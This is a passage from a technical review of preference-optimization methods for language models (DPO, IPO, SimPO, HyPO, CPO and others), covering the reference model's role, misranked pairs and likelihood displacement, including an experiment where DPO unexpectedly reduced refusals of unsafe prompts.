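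Stopping early therefore helps limit how far the model moves from the reference, as the KL penalty does in RLHF. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) summarizes an argument that the separate reward model in RLHF also restrains the model. A reward model trained on many pairs usually gives finite scores, even to responses that won their only comparison. DPO doesn't train a separate reward model, so it may end up putting nearly all the probability on one response.

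### IPO and its finite target

Identity preference optimization (IPO), an alternative to DPO from 2023, gives each pair a fixed target. As *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* explains, its objective keeps the KL penalty but replaces the reward with the probability that a response wins against one from a fixed comparison policy. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so the rewards of two responses can differ by at most 1, and the correction to the reference margin can be at most $1/\beta$. For a dataset of labelled pairs, the objective leads to a squared loss:

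$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \Big(\Delta - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2$$

Here $\beta$ is again the coefficient on the KL penalty. The loss is zero when the relative margin is exactly $1/(2\beta)$, which is 5 nats for $\beta = 0.1$. If the margin grows past this target, the loss rises again and gradient updates reduce the margin.

IPO's finite target stops it from pushing the margin up without limit, as DPO does, but it can also keep a pair in the wrong order. With $\beta = 0.1$, a pair that starts with a deficit of 20 nats has zero IPO loss when the policy's margin is −15. Chen and colleagues prove the general result: if the deficit is larger than $1/(2\beta)$, zero loss guarantees a wrong ranking. Correcting a deficit of 20 nats requires a $\beta$ below 0.025, and correcting one of 50 nats requires a $\beta$ below 0.01. Chen and colleagues note that one could instead set a separate target for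 each pair, based on its reference margin.

IPO's target is also the same however strongly people agree, which *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) criticizes. With one label per pair and $\beta = 0.1$, the target is 5 nats whether 55 or 90 percent of people prefer $y_w$. Under the Bradley-Terry model, those shares imply corrections of 2.0 and 22.0 nats.

The evidence for IPO is mixed. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes an experiment on a synthetic bandit problem, a simple choice among a few actions, in which DPO was prone to overfitting and IPO could avoid it. But IPO did somewhat worse than DPO when Yang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with each method. They tested the models on AlpacaEval 2, where a judge model compares a model's answers with GPT-4's. After a correction for answer length, the IPO model won 20.4 percent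 of comparisons and the DPO model won 25.1 percent.

IPO limits only the gap between the two responses. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that IPO's loss does not keep the probability of either response close to the reference model's. Both probabilities can therefore fall together, as they can with DPO.

### Are DPO and RLHF equivalent only for some pairs?

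Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO by showing that it optimizes the same objective as RLHF. Yang and colleagues argue, based on the pairs that stay wrong at the optimum, that this equivalence holds only if the optimal RLHF policy ranks every training pair correctly. This requires every deficit to be smaller than the correction $(r_w - r_l)/\beta$.

If a deficit is larger, they argue, DPO improves the policy only relative to the reference model and can leave it in an "undesirable solution space". This is the set of policies whose margin on a pair is above the reference margin but still below zero. For a reference margin of −20, these are the policies with a margin between −20 and 0. Reward accuracy counts all of them as successes.

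This space exists for every pessimistic pair, including those that the optimal policy would rank correctly, but it is less clear that DPO gets trapped there. The gradient's weight starts at 1/2 on every pair, whatever the reference margin, although Yang and colleagues write that the gradient is small when that margin is strongly negative. As the policy moves through the space, the weight falls to $\sigma(-\beta c)$. For a deficit $c$ of 20 nats and $\beta = 0.1$, it falls to 0.119, which slows training but doesn't stop it.

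The weight depends on how far the policy has moved from the reference model, and it keeps falling smoothly as the margin passes zero and the ranking flips. Every pessimistic pair that gradual training corrects must first pass through the undesirable space, so a pair found there partway through a run is not necessarily stuck.

A more basic problem with the claim about DPO's derivation is that the derivation holds whether the optimal margin $m^*$ is positive or negative. It replaces the reward difference $r_w - r_l$ with $\beta(m^* - m_{\text{ref}})$, which only rearranges the formula for the optimal margin. In the earlier example with 80 percent agreement, the optimal margin is −6.1 and the reference margin is −20. The difference is 13.9 nats, multiplying by $\beta = 0.1$ gives 1.39, and $\sigma(1.39)$ is 0.80. The formula recovers the raters' preferences exactly, even though the optimal policy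 ranks the pair incorrectly.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the substitution holds regardless of sign and that their condition is necessary only for the two objectives to be equivalent. To prove that equivalence requires the condition, they take a pair that violates it and slightly increase the optimal RLHF policy's margin on that pair. This lowers the DPO loss, so the optimal RLHF policy cannot be the best policy for DPO.

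However, this step never uses the violated condition. With a single label, a higher margin lowers the DPO loss on every pair, including one that the reference model already ranks correctly by 20 nats. By the same argument, DPO and RLHF would differ on all pairs. In the other half of the proof, Yang and colleagues assume that the optimal RLHF policy also minimizes the DPO loss. This holds when the data reflect the actual shares of raters, but not for the single-label loss they write down, which has no finite minimum.

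If labels are treated consistently, the difference between RLHF and DPO depends on the kind of label rather than on how the reference model ranks the pair. When the data contain the true vote shares and the policy can represent the solution, the optimal RLHF policy also minimizes the DPO loss, even on pairs that policy ranks incorrectly. When each pair has a single label, the DPO loss has no finite optimum on any pair.

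The work of Yang and colleagues still supports a narrower point, that a low DPO loss does not guarantee a correct ranking. Equivalence to RLHF does not guarantee one either, because the optimal RLHF policy can itself rank a pair incorrectly.

Their experiments also suggest that the quality of the reference model matters. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the rejected responses from 20, 30 or 40 percent of the data, then used the resulting model as both the starting point and the reference model for DPO on the remaining pairs. The share of pessimistic pairs rose from 53 percent in the 20 percent setting to 60 percent in the 40 percent setting. DPO's length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 were 17.2, 15.5 and 16.0 percent, respectively.

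These win rates come from a different judge than the main results, so they don't show how much the corruption hurt performance. The corrupted model was also both the policy's starting point and its reference model, which makes the effects of the two roles hard to separate. But Yang and colleagues' own method, which adds an extra margin to the DPO loss, reached 24 to 28 percent from the same corrupted models, so a bad starting point alone cannot account for DPO's low scores.

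Yang and colleagues also tracked the share of training pairs in the undesirable space. The share was zero at the start, rose as pessimistic pairs began to improve, and fell as some of them crossed zero. Under DPO, many pairs stayed just below zero. Yang and colleagues attribute this to weak gradients, but the weight formula doesn't explain why pairs would collect there.

### When keeping the reference order is the right trade-off

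Some pairs stay in the wrong order even when training works as intended, because reversing the order would increase the KL penalty by more than it would increase the reward.

Suppose $y_w$ and $y_l$ are the only possible responses and the reference margin is −20. The reference model then gives $y_w$ a probability of about two in a billion and $y_l$ the rest. A policy that raises $y_w$ to 50 percent has a KL divergence of 9.3 nats from the reference model, so with $\beta = 0.1$ the penalty is 0.93. If 80 percent of raters prefer $y_w$, the average reward rises by only 0.69, and the policy scores worse than the reference model. If 90 percent prefer it, the average reward rises by 1.10, and the policy scores better.

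There are practical reasons to accept this trade-off. The penalty guards against errors in the reward model. Yuan and colleagues also acknowledge that the reference model's order may be correct and the label wrong, in which case pushing harder to reverse the pair could amplify the error. And when a large deficit comes mostly from length, reversing it would mean making one particular long text more probable than a short, common reply, which would benefit few users.

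Yang and colleagues accept this defence for RLHF. They write that even if RLHF's optimal policy favours a rejected response, it is still optimal for the stated objective, and a developer who dislikes the result can lower $\beta$ or improve the reward model. They object to DPO because a developer can't tell from its loss curve that anything is wrong.

The defence also depends on whether researchers weigh the trade-off when they set $\beta$. Yuan and colleagues chose between 0.01 and 0.1 by comparing validation loss, a common way to set such a parameter. For a deficit of 20 nats, the break-even share is 55 percent at 0.01 and 88 percent at 0.1. The choice can therefore determine whether the optimal policy follows a clear majority of raters, even though nobody has considered the pairs in question.

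The defence is weaker still for DPO with single labels, because a run that stops early does not reach the RLHF optimum. Suppose two pairs each have a reference margin of −20, and 80 percent of raters prefer $y_w$ on the first and 99 percent on the second. With $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal RLHF policy has a margin of −6.1 on the first pair and +26 on the second, so only the second ends up in the right order. If each pair has one label in favour of $y_w$, the DPO loss treats them identically. A short run could leave both in the wrong order, even though 99 percent of raters prefer $y_w$ on the second.

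## What happens when the reference is removed, weakened or updated?

If the reference model keeps pairs in the wrong order, changing its role in the loss should allow training to correct some of them. Researchers have removed the reference, scaled it, updated it during training and swapped it for a better model.

All these experiments are limited because the policy usually starts from the reference model. If that model ranks a pair wrongly by 20 nats, the policy must still make up those 20 nats, even if the loss no longer includes the reference. The experiments therefore test the effect of the reference term in the loss, but not the effect of the ranking that the policy inherits.

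### Scaling the reference term

Chen and colleagues multiplied the reference margin in the DPO loss by a factor $\gamma$:

$$\mathcal{L}_\gamma = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(m - \gamma\, m_{\text{ref}})\big)$$

Setting $\gamma = 1$ gives ordinary DPO, and setting $\gamma = 0$ removes the reference. The table shows the effect on a pair with a deficit of 20 nats and $\beta = 0.1$. The last column uses the simplified calculation from the previous section, which assumes the pair is the only one in training.

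| γ | Gradient weight at the start | Loss at the flip | Gradient weight at the flip | Time to flip, relative to DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.88 | 0.693 | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.313 | 0.27 | 0.52 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.127 | 0.12 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.018 | 0.02 | 5.9 |

Without the reference, this pair takes about a third as long to flip, but the speedup depends on $\beta$. At $\beta = 0.01$, the reference term is already weak, so removing it shortens the time by only about 10 percent.

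A smaller $\gamma$ instead lowers the starting weight of pairs that the reference model ranks correctly. If the reference favours $y_w$ by 20 nats, the weight falls from 0.5 to 0.12 when $\gamma$ goes from 1 to 0. Weakening the reference therefore shifts the training signal toward pairs that the model ranks incorrectly.

Chen and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B with nine values of $\gamma$, from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.25, for five epochs each. They measured the ranking accuracy and win rate of the best model for each value, with GPT-4 judging 500 responses to training prompts. Ranking accuracy and win rate rose together among models whose parameters stayed close to the reference model's, but among models that moved further away, ranking accuracy kept rising while win rate fell. The two measures agreed best when $\gamma$ was large.

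The same pattern appeared during a single epoch of ordinary DPO. The loss on test data was still falling when the win rate began to decline, so this was not overfitting in the usual sense. Chen and colleagues suspect that pushing the margin too far damages the general writing ability the model gained in pretraining.

The sweep supports the idea that the reference term holds rankings in place, but it also suggests that better rankings can come with worse text. It tracked the overall share of correctly ranked pairs, not individual pairs, so it can't show whether the gains came from pairs with large deficits.

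### Training without a reference

SimPO removes the reference entirely. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, replaced the relative margin with a difference between average log-probabilities per token:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log\sigma\Big(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - h\Big)$$

$|y|$ is the number of tokens in a response and $h$ is a target margin. Good values were 2.0 to 2.5 for $\beta$ and 0.5 to 1.5 for $h$. This $\beta$ multiplies a per-token average, so its values are not comparable with DPO's.

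SimPO removes the reference but also changes how the loss treats length, so its results don't isolate the effect of the reference. Suppose $y_w$ has 300 tokens with an average log-probability of −0.9, and $y_l$ has 200 tokens with an average of −1.0. The totals are −270 and −200, so the rejected response is ahead by 70 nats in total, even though the preferred response is ahead by 0.1 nats per token. SimPO's per-token score ranks this pair correctly from the start, but a count of misranked pairs based on total log-probability would include it.

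Meng and colleagues measured rankings as well as win rates. After DPO, the preferred response had the higher average log-probability in only about half of the training pairs. SimPO ranked held-out pairs more accurately than DPO did. On AlpacaEval 2, a Mistral 7B model had a length-corrected win rate of 21.5 percent with SimPO, compared with 15.1 percent with DPO. For the instruction-tuned version, the rates were 32.1 percent with SimPO and 26.8 percent with DPO.

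Odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO) also has no reference, and it combines supervised fine-tuning and preference training in one stage:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}} = -\log p(y_w) - \lambda \log\sigma\Big(\log\frac{p(y_w)}{1-p(y_w)} - \log\frac{p(y_l)}{1-p(y_l)}\Big)$$

In this formula, $p(y)$ is the geometric mean of a response's token probabilities, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the preference term. The first term directly raises the probability of the preferred response. In the same Mistral experiments, ORPO won 14.7 and 24.5 percent of comparisons, slightly fewer than DPO did.

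The advantage of reference-free methods depends heavily on how well the DPO baseline is tuned. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) found that the best $\beta$ for DPO was much smaller than the values used for Zephyr and Tulu 2. With that setting, the reference-free alternatives did not outperform DPO, and DPO outperformed ORPO, reversing the previously reported result. These results concern overall performance, not how many pairs changed order.

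SimPO's lead over DPO also varies between later studies. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Yuan and colleagues measured a lead of 5.1 points on AlpacaEval 2, while Yang and colleagues measured 0.8.

### Updating or replacing the reference

Trust region DPO (TR-DPO), from *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (2024), keeps the DPO loss but updates the reference model during training. A hard update copies the policy's parameters into the reference model after a fixed number of steps. A soft update mixes a share of the policy's parameters into the reference model.

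A hard update resets every pair's relative margin to zero and its gradient weight to 1/2. If a pair starts with a deficit of 20 nats, $\beta = 0.1$, and an update happens each time the pair has gained 5 nats, its weight never drops below 0.38 and it flips in a little over half the time it would take under ordinary DPO.

Updates also change the optimum that training moves towards. Li, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs*, derived the result for training in $N$ stages, where each stage uses the previous stage's policy as its reference:

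$$\pi_N(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, \exp\Big(\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_{t=1}^{N} r_t(x,y)\Big)$$

The rewards add up across stages, while the original reference $\pi_0$ counts only once. In the earlier example with 80 percent agreement, one stage moves the optimal margin from −20 to −6.1. A second stage with the same rewards moves it to +7.7, which reverses the ranking. Two such stages have the same optimum as one stage with $\beta$ halved, so updating the reference is partly another way of weakening it.

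Li and colleagues applied this method in three stages, from easy to hard pairs, to models that answer questions about images. Hallucination rates fell by up to 62.9 percent. But the researchers also introduced a new dataset and a new loss, and they measured hallucinations, not rankings, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of the reference alone.

Another option is to keep the reference fixed but choose a better one. *sDPO* (2024) compared three references for training two 7B models on UltraFeedback: the starting model, SOLAR-0-70B, and a 7B model that had already gone through DPO. The DPO-trained 7B model gave the best results, ahead of the much more capable 70B model.

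The gradient weight suggests why a reference model's prior preference training might matter more than its size. Suppose the policy has a margin of −20 on a pair and a separate reference model has a margin of +5. With $\beta = 0.1$, the initial weight is 0.92 instead of 0.5, and it falls to 0.5 only when the policy ranks the pair correctly by 5 nats. A larger reference model has this effect only if it ranks the pairs better. However, the *sDPO* comparison measured performance, not how many pairs each reference helped to reverse.

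### Changing the loss only for pessimistic pairs

Yuan and colleagues wanted to keep the reference where it agrees with the labels. Their method, Hybrid-DPO (HyPO), replaces a negative reference margin with zero:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{HyPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(m - \max\{0,\, m_{\text{ref}}\})\big)$$

The method is identical to DPO on pairs that the reference model ranks correctly. On pessimistic pairs, which the reference model ranks incorrectly, it uses a loss without a reference. In the paper's example of premature satisfaction, dropping the reference raises the gradient weight from 0.12 to 0.73.

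The matched comparison from the previous section is the cleanest test of the reference among these studies. In that comparison, this change alone raised ranking accuracy from 55.9 to 60.4 percent. The average margin on pessimistic pairs also rose faster under HyPO than under DPO, and HyPO's answers won 55.9 percent of direct comparisons with DPO's.

The reference term therefore holds some pairs in place. But without it, the model still ranked about 40 percent of held-out pairs in the wrong order, so it can't be the main obstacle for most of them, at least in this short run with $\beta = 0.01$. The inherited deficits and limited training remain possible explanations.

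The next table shows length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2 from the main experiments of Yuan and colleagues. All figures are percentages.

| Method | Role of the reference | Mistral 7B Base | Mistral 7B Instruct | Llama 3 8B Base | Llama 3 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Fixed | 22.6 | 35.1 | 24.3 | 40.9 |
| SimPO | None | 27.3 | 38.4 | 30.7 | 46.0 |
| TR-DPO | Updated | 24.9 | 36.5 | 31.8 | 46.7 |
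| HyPO, full version | Better model, ignored on pessimistic pairs | 32.8 | 38.9 | 34.7 | 49.5 |

All three alternatives beat DPO in every setting. HyPO also did best on Qwen 2.5 7B, with 38.0 percent against 33.7 for SimPO and 27.9 for DPO. However, the full version of HyPO also uses a reference model already trained with SimPO and an extra target margin of 10 nats.

Yuan and colleagues tested these additions separately on the Llama models. The full version beat DPO by 8.9 points, averaged over four win rates. Removing the extra margin reduced that lead by 1.5 points, removing the better reference reduced it by 4.1, and removing both reduced it by 4.2. The change to pessimistic pairs alone therefore accounted for about 4.7 points, roughly half of the total gain.

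Yang and colleagues took a different approach with constrained preference optimization (CPO), which shares its abbreviation with an older method, contrastive preference optimization. They added a bonus for a higher margin to the RLHF objective, which leads to the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CPO}} = -\log\sigma\Big(\beta\Delta - \kappa\Big[\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} + \frac{1}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\Big]\Big)$$

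where $\kappa$ sets the strength of the bonus. The subtracted term keeps the gradient weight high for longer. It is the same if the two responses trade places, so it strengthens the signal on correctly ranked pairs as well as pessimistic ones.

The formula is hard to apply literally. A 200-token response whose tokens each have a probability of 0.5 has a total probability of about $6 \times 10^{-61}$, and its inverse would be far larger than everything else in the loss. Yang and colleagues set $\kappa$ to 0.25, which seems to require probabilities closer to a per-token scale.

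On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, CPO won 26.6 percent of length-corrected comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 25.9 percent for SimPO and 25.1 percent for DPO. The difference was larger on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 technical prompts, where CPO scored 32.6 percent, SimPO 30.0 and DPO 28.9. The 90 percent confidence intervals of CPO and SimPO overlap.

In the runs with deliberately corrupted reference models, the share of pairs that had improved but were still in the wrong order dropped faster under CPO than under DPO.

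The evidence on HyPO's rule conflicts. Yang and colleagues tested DPO with negative reference margins set to zero, and it won 23.9 percent of comparisons, against 34.0 percent for CPO. They used a newer judge for this test and reported no DPO score from it, so the result doesn't show that the rule is worse than DPO. The change of judge probably matters a great deal, since CPO scored 26.6 percent with the older judge in the main experiment.

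### Is the reference what separates good methods from bad ones?

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, compared eight methods under a common training procedure. Some score a response by dividing its probability under the policy by its probability under the reference model. Others, such as ORPO, use the odds of the response under the policy alone. The methods are also either pairwise, with a loss that depends on the difference between the scores of the two responses in a pair, or pointwise, with a loss that pushes each score up or down separately.

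ORPO's apparent weakness came partly from training in a single stage. On Llama 3.1 8B, one-stage ORPO won 14.8 percent of length-corrected comparisons on AlpacaEval 2. When Gorbatovski and colleagues ran supervised fine-tuning first and then used only ORPO's preference term, it won 24.1 percent, about the same as DPO's 23.4. They also added a coefficient $\beta$ to scale the odds, and tuning it added 3.5 points in a separate setup.

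With tuned settings, the choice between a reference ratio and an odds ratio made no consistent difference. On a summarization task, seven of the eight methods won 90 to 93 percent of comparisons. On Arena-Hard with Llama 3.1 8B, the four pairwise methods scored 19.0 to 21.5 percent, and the four pointwise methods scored 13.5 to 17.3 percent. Two of the pairwise methods, DPO and IPO, use a reference, while the other two, SimPO and ORPO, do not. The pairwise methods also scored higher with Mistral 7B, but results for a 3B model were mixed.

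This is strong evidence that the reference term is not the main limit on output quality, but weaker evidence about stuck pairs, because the main results are win rates.

Tuning may also explain part of the agreement between methods. When $\beta$ is small, DPO's gradient weights stay close to 1/2 on most pairs whether or not the loss includes the reference. A well-tuned DPO run can therefore behave much like a reference-free one. This would fit the finding that DPO matches reference-free methods once $\beta$ is low enough.

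### What the reference provides

In the RLHF objective, the reference model supplies a prior about which text is plausible. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* proves that preference training without a reference is equivalent to maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which rewards a policy for spreading its probability widely. The optimal policy is proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$, with no factor for the reference. If a fluent answer and a string of random words have the same reward, the optimal policy gives them the same probability.

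Training runs stop far from that optimum because they start from a fluent model and take small steps. Meng and colleagues found that models trained with SimPO kept a low KL divergence from their starting model without any penalty. They credit a small learning rate, varied preference data and the tendency of language models to learn from new data without losing what they learned before. Other parts of the loss also affected the answers, which were longer and worse without length normalization, and worse when the target margin was too large.

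The reference appears to help most when the starting model has had little supervised fine-tuning. Gorbatovski and colleagues trained starting models on different fractions of UltraChat, a dataset of about 208,000 conversations. With 1 to 5 percent of the data, DPO and IPO did better than the other methods, including the reference-free SimPO and ORPO. With about 10 percent, every method performed nearly as well as it did with the full dataset. The researchers reused hyperparameters chosen for the full dataset, so different settings might have narrowed the gap for the reference-free methods.

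## Why can the preferred answer become less likely?

The preferred response can become less likely even as the DPO loss falls, because the loss falls whenever the gap between the two responses' likelihoods widens in favor of the preferred one. Removing or updating the reference model doesn't change this. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call the effect likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*.

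They call displacement benign if the responses that gain probability instead are about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if those responses are much worse. Their explanation starts with how a model scores single tokens.

### One prompt and two one-token answers

A language model predicts the next token in two stages. The network first turns the text so far into a vector $\mathbf{h}$, the hidden embedding. It then takes the dot product of $\mathbf{h}$ with a stored vector $W_z$ for each token $z$, the token's unembedding. The result is a score called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

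$$\pi(z \mid x) = \frac{e^{W_z \cdot \mathbf{h}}}{\sum_v e^{W_v \cdot \mathbf{h}}}$$

Suppose both responses consist of a single token, with unembeddings $W_w$ and $W_l$. The denominator is the same for both, so it cancels in the margin:

$$m = \log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi(y_l \mid x) = (W_w - W_l) \cdot \mathbf{h}$$

The gradient of $m$ with respect to $\mathbf{h}$ is $W_w - W_l$. Since the DPO loss falls as the margin rises, a training step moves $\mathbf{h}$ by some positive multiple $\epsilon$ of this vector. The logit of every token then changes by

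$$\epsilon\, W_z \cdot (W_w - W_l)$$

This includes tokens in neither response. The preferred token's own logit changes by $\epsilon(\|W_w\|^2 - W_w \cdot W_l)$, which is negative if the rejected token's unembedding points in a similar direction to the preferred token's and is longer.

Suppose the preferred token is "No", the rejected token is "Never", and "Yes" is the only other token. Let the unembeddings of "No", "Never" and "Yes" be (2, 0), (3, −1) and (−2, 0). Subtracting the unembedding of "Never" from that of "No" gives (−1, 1), and moving $\mathbf{h}$ by this amount changes the logits by −2 for "No", −4 for "Never" and +2 for "Yes". The margin of "No" over "Never" grows by 2, as intended, but "Yes" gains on both. The first coordinate acts as a scale from "yes" to "no", and "Never" lies further along it than "No", so moving $\mathbf{h}$ away from "Never" also moves it towards "Yes".

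The table shows the effect on the probabilities, with $\beta = 0.1$.

| Distance moved along (−1, 1) | No | Never | Yes | Margin | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 1.95 | 0.693 |
| 0.25 | 0.54 | 0.05 | 0.42 | 2.45 | 0.668 |
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.001 | 0.94 | 3.95 | 0.598 |

The starting probabilities matter too. In this example, "No" loses probability only while "Yes" is more than half as likely as "Never". If "Yes" starts below that level, "No" at first gains probability from "Never". But every step makes "Yes" more likely relative to "Never", so "No" eventually falls.

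Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, observed such a rise and fall when they trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct with DPO. The log-probability of the preferred response rose slowly and then declined, while that of the rejected response fell throughout. The example contradicts their further claim that a DPO step can never shrink the difference between the two plain probabilities. The difference between "No" and "Never" drops from 0.60 to 0.49 even as the gap between their logarithms grows.

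The example holds the unembeddings fixed, but training changes them too. A step adds a multiple of $\mathbf{h}$ to $W_w$ and subtracts the same multiple from $W_l$, which always helps the preferred token. Razin and colleagues prove that if only the unembeddings train, displacement cannot occur for a single pair of one-token responses. When both train, the outcome depends on the lengths of the vectors. With the unembeddings in the example and equal learning rates, the helpful effect would be larger and "No" would become more likely. If all three unembeddings were twice as long, with the same starting probabilities, "No" would become less likely.

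### Does this happen in real models?

Razin and colleagues tested the one-token case on OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B. Each prompt contained a statement and a question about whether the model would say it. After brief supervised fine-tuning, they trained each model with DPO on a single prompt for 100 steps, and repeated the run with up to ten different prompts. They discarded runs in which the loss ever rose, so unstable training can't explain the results.

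| Model | Preferred | Rejected | Largest fall in the preferred token's probability | Gaining tokens with a different meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes | No | 0.96 to 0.27 | None listed |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | Yes | No | 0.99 to 0.77 | None listed |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 to 0.03 | None listed |
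| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

The preferred token's probability fell by between 0.21 and 0.96. When the two tokens in a pair were opposites, the lost probability went mainly to variants of the preferred token, such as "yes" in lower case or with a leading space. When the two tokens had similar meanings, tokens with a different or opposite meaning also gained probability.

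These figures overstate the lasting damage because they measure the largest drop between any two training steps. In four of the six settings, the preferred token was more likely after 100 steps than before training. In the Llama runs, "Sure" had gained 0.86 on average by then. The catastrophic phase was short in the OLMo runs trained to prefer "No" to "Never". "Yes", the opposite answer, gained 0.40 on average in the first five steps, but by step 25 nearly all the gains had gone to "no" and "No" with a leading space.

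The experiment still shows that displacement can happen without several of the causes proposed earlier. Other researchers had attributed it to limited model capacity, to training on many examples or tokens, or to the supervised stage before DPO. But it occurred here in an 8-billion-parameter model that had only one pair of one-token responses to learn. Razin and colleagues also found that the preferred answer became less likely in base models that had skipped the supervised stage, and in models trained with IPO.

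More training pairs can make displacement worse. The hidden embeddings of different prompts almost always had positive dot products, so an update that raises the probability of "Sure" on one prompt tends to raise it on others. This can lower the probability of "Yes" on a prompt where "Yes" is preferred, even if the two preference pairs don't contradict each other.

### Longer answers and the CHES score

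In a longer response, each position has its own hidden embedding, but all positions share the same unembeddings. When training makes a token less likely at one position, it subtracts a multiple of that position's hidden embedding from the token's unembedding. This also changes the token's logit at every other position, in proportion to the dot product of the two positions' hidden embeddings. If the preferred and rejected responses have similar hidden embeddings, making the rejected response less likely therefore makes the preferred response less likely too.

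Let $\mathbf{h}^w_k$ be the hidden embedding from which the model predicts token $k$ of the preferred response, and $\mathbf{h}^l_{k'}$ the same for token $k'$ of the rejected one. Razin and colleagues prove that, besides the effects of the first token's unembeddings, the preferred response is pushed down more the larger this quantity is:

$$\sum_{k,k'} a^-_{k,k'}\; \mathbf{h}^w_k \cdot \mathbf{h}^l_{k'} \;-\; \sum_{k,k'} a^+_{k,k'}\; \mathbf{h}^w_k \cdot \mathbf{h}^w_{k'}$$

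The coefficients lie between −2 and 2 and depend on how the model's prediction errors at the two positions overlap. On average, more than 69 percent of them were positive across the three models and two datasets that Razin and colleagues checked. Setting them all to 1 gives the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. With $H_w$ and $H_l$ for the sums of the hidden embeddings of each response, it is

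$$\text{CHES} = H_w \cdot H_l - \|H_w\|^2$$

The first term measures how much the two responses overlap, and therefore how much the push against the rejected response also affects the preferred one. The second term measures the preferred response's overlap with itself, which reflects how strongly its own positions support one another. A higher score predicts more displacement. For example, if $H_w$ is (3, 1), the score is 13 − 10 = 3 when $H_l$ is (4, 1) and 6 − 10 = −4 when $H_l$ is (1, 3).

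Length affects the score because most hidden embeddings of current models have positive dot products with one another. A longer rejected response adds more positive terms to the first part of the score, so high-scoring pairs often have a rejected response longer than the preferred one. A second version of the score removes most of this effect by averaging each response's hidden embeddings instead of summing them.

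The pairs most affected by displacement may therefore differ from those that stay in the wrong order. In the VPN example, the most extreme misranked pair that Chen, Malladi and colleagues describe, the preferred response was much longer than the rejected one. Razin and colleagues also note that in their experiments the preferred response usually remained more likely than the rejected one, even after its probability had dropped.

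### Testing the score

Razin and colleagues calculated the CHES score for every pair in samples from UltraFeedback and AlpacaFarm, which takes one pass of the model over the data. They then chose five groups of 512 pairs, centred on the 0th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 100th percentiles of the score, and used DPO to train a separate model on each group for one epoch.

On UltraFeedback, ranking the groups by score gave exactly the same order as ranking them by how much the log-probability of their preferred responses fell. In the groups with low scores, it rose. The results were similar on AlpacaFarm and with IPO.

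Two other measures of similarity did not predict displacement: edit distance, which is the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other, and the dot product of the two responses' final hidden embeddings. However, Razin and colleagues did not compare CHES with the difference in length between the responses. Since the unnormalized CHES score partly tracks length, it is unclear how much the other information in the embeddings helps it predict displacement.

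### Training a model to refuse

Displacement was most harmful in a safety experiment. Razin and colleagues wanted Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests more often. They took 435 unsafe prompts from SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of such requests, and had each model write two responses to every prompt. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not, and refusals counted as preferred. If both responses were of the same type, a reward model chose the preferred one.

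After one epoch of DPO on 85 percent of the prompts, the refusal rate on those prompts fell from 74.4 to 33.4 percent for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5 to 54.8 percent for Gemma-2B-IT. The rates on the held-out prompts fell by similar amounts.

The models already refused most of the prompts, so both responses were refusals for more than 70 percent of them. Two refusals are similar, like "No" and "Never", so training that makes one less likely also makes the other less likely, and the lost probability can go to text that complies with the request. Pairs with two refusals or two non-refusals tended to have higher length-normalized CHES scores than pairs with one of each. The refusal rate dropped when Razin and colleagues trained only on pairs with two refusals, and also when they trained only on pairs with two non-refusals.

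The learning rate may have made the effect larger. Razin and colleagues used $5 \times 10^{-6}$, which was the highest of five values at which training remained stable and 50 times the rate in their other experiments.

### Filtering, an SFT term and DPO-Positive

One remedy is to remove the pairs that cause the problem. Razin and colleagues repeated the refusal training with only the 5 percent of pairs that had the lowest length-normalized CHES scores. This raised the refusal rate above its starting level instead of lowering it. Keeping up to 15 percent of the pairs gave similar results, but the refusal rate fell again when they kept more.

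Five percent of this dataset is about 18 pairs, less than one batch of 32. The filtered run therefore involved much less training than the full one, which by itself would limit the damage. But less training can't explain why the refusal rate went up, so the choice of pairs must have mattered too.

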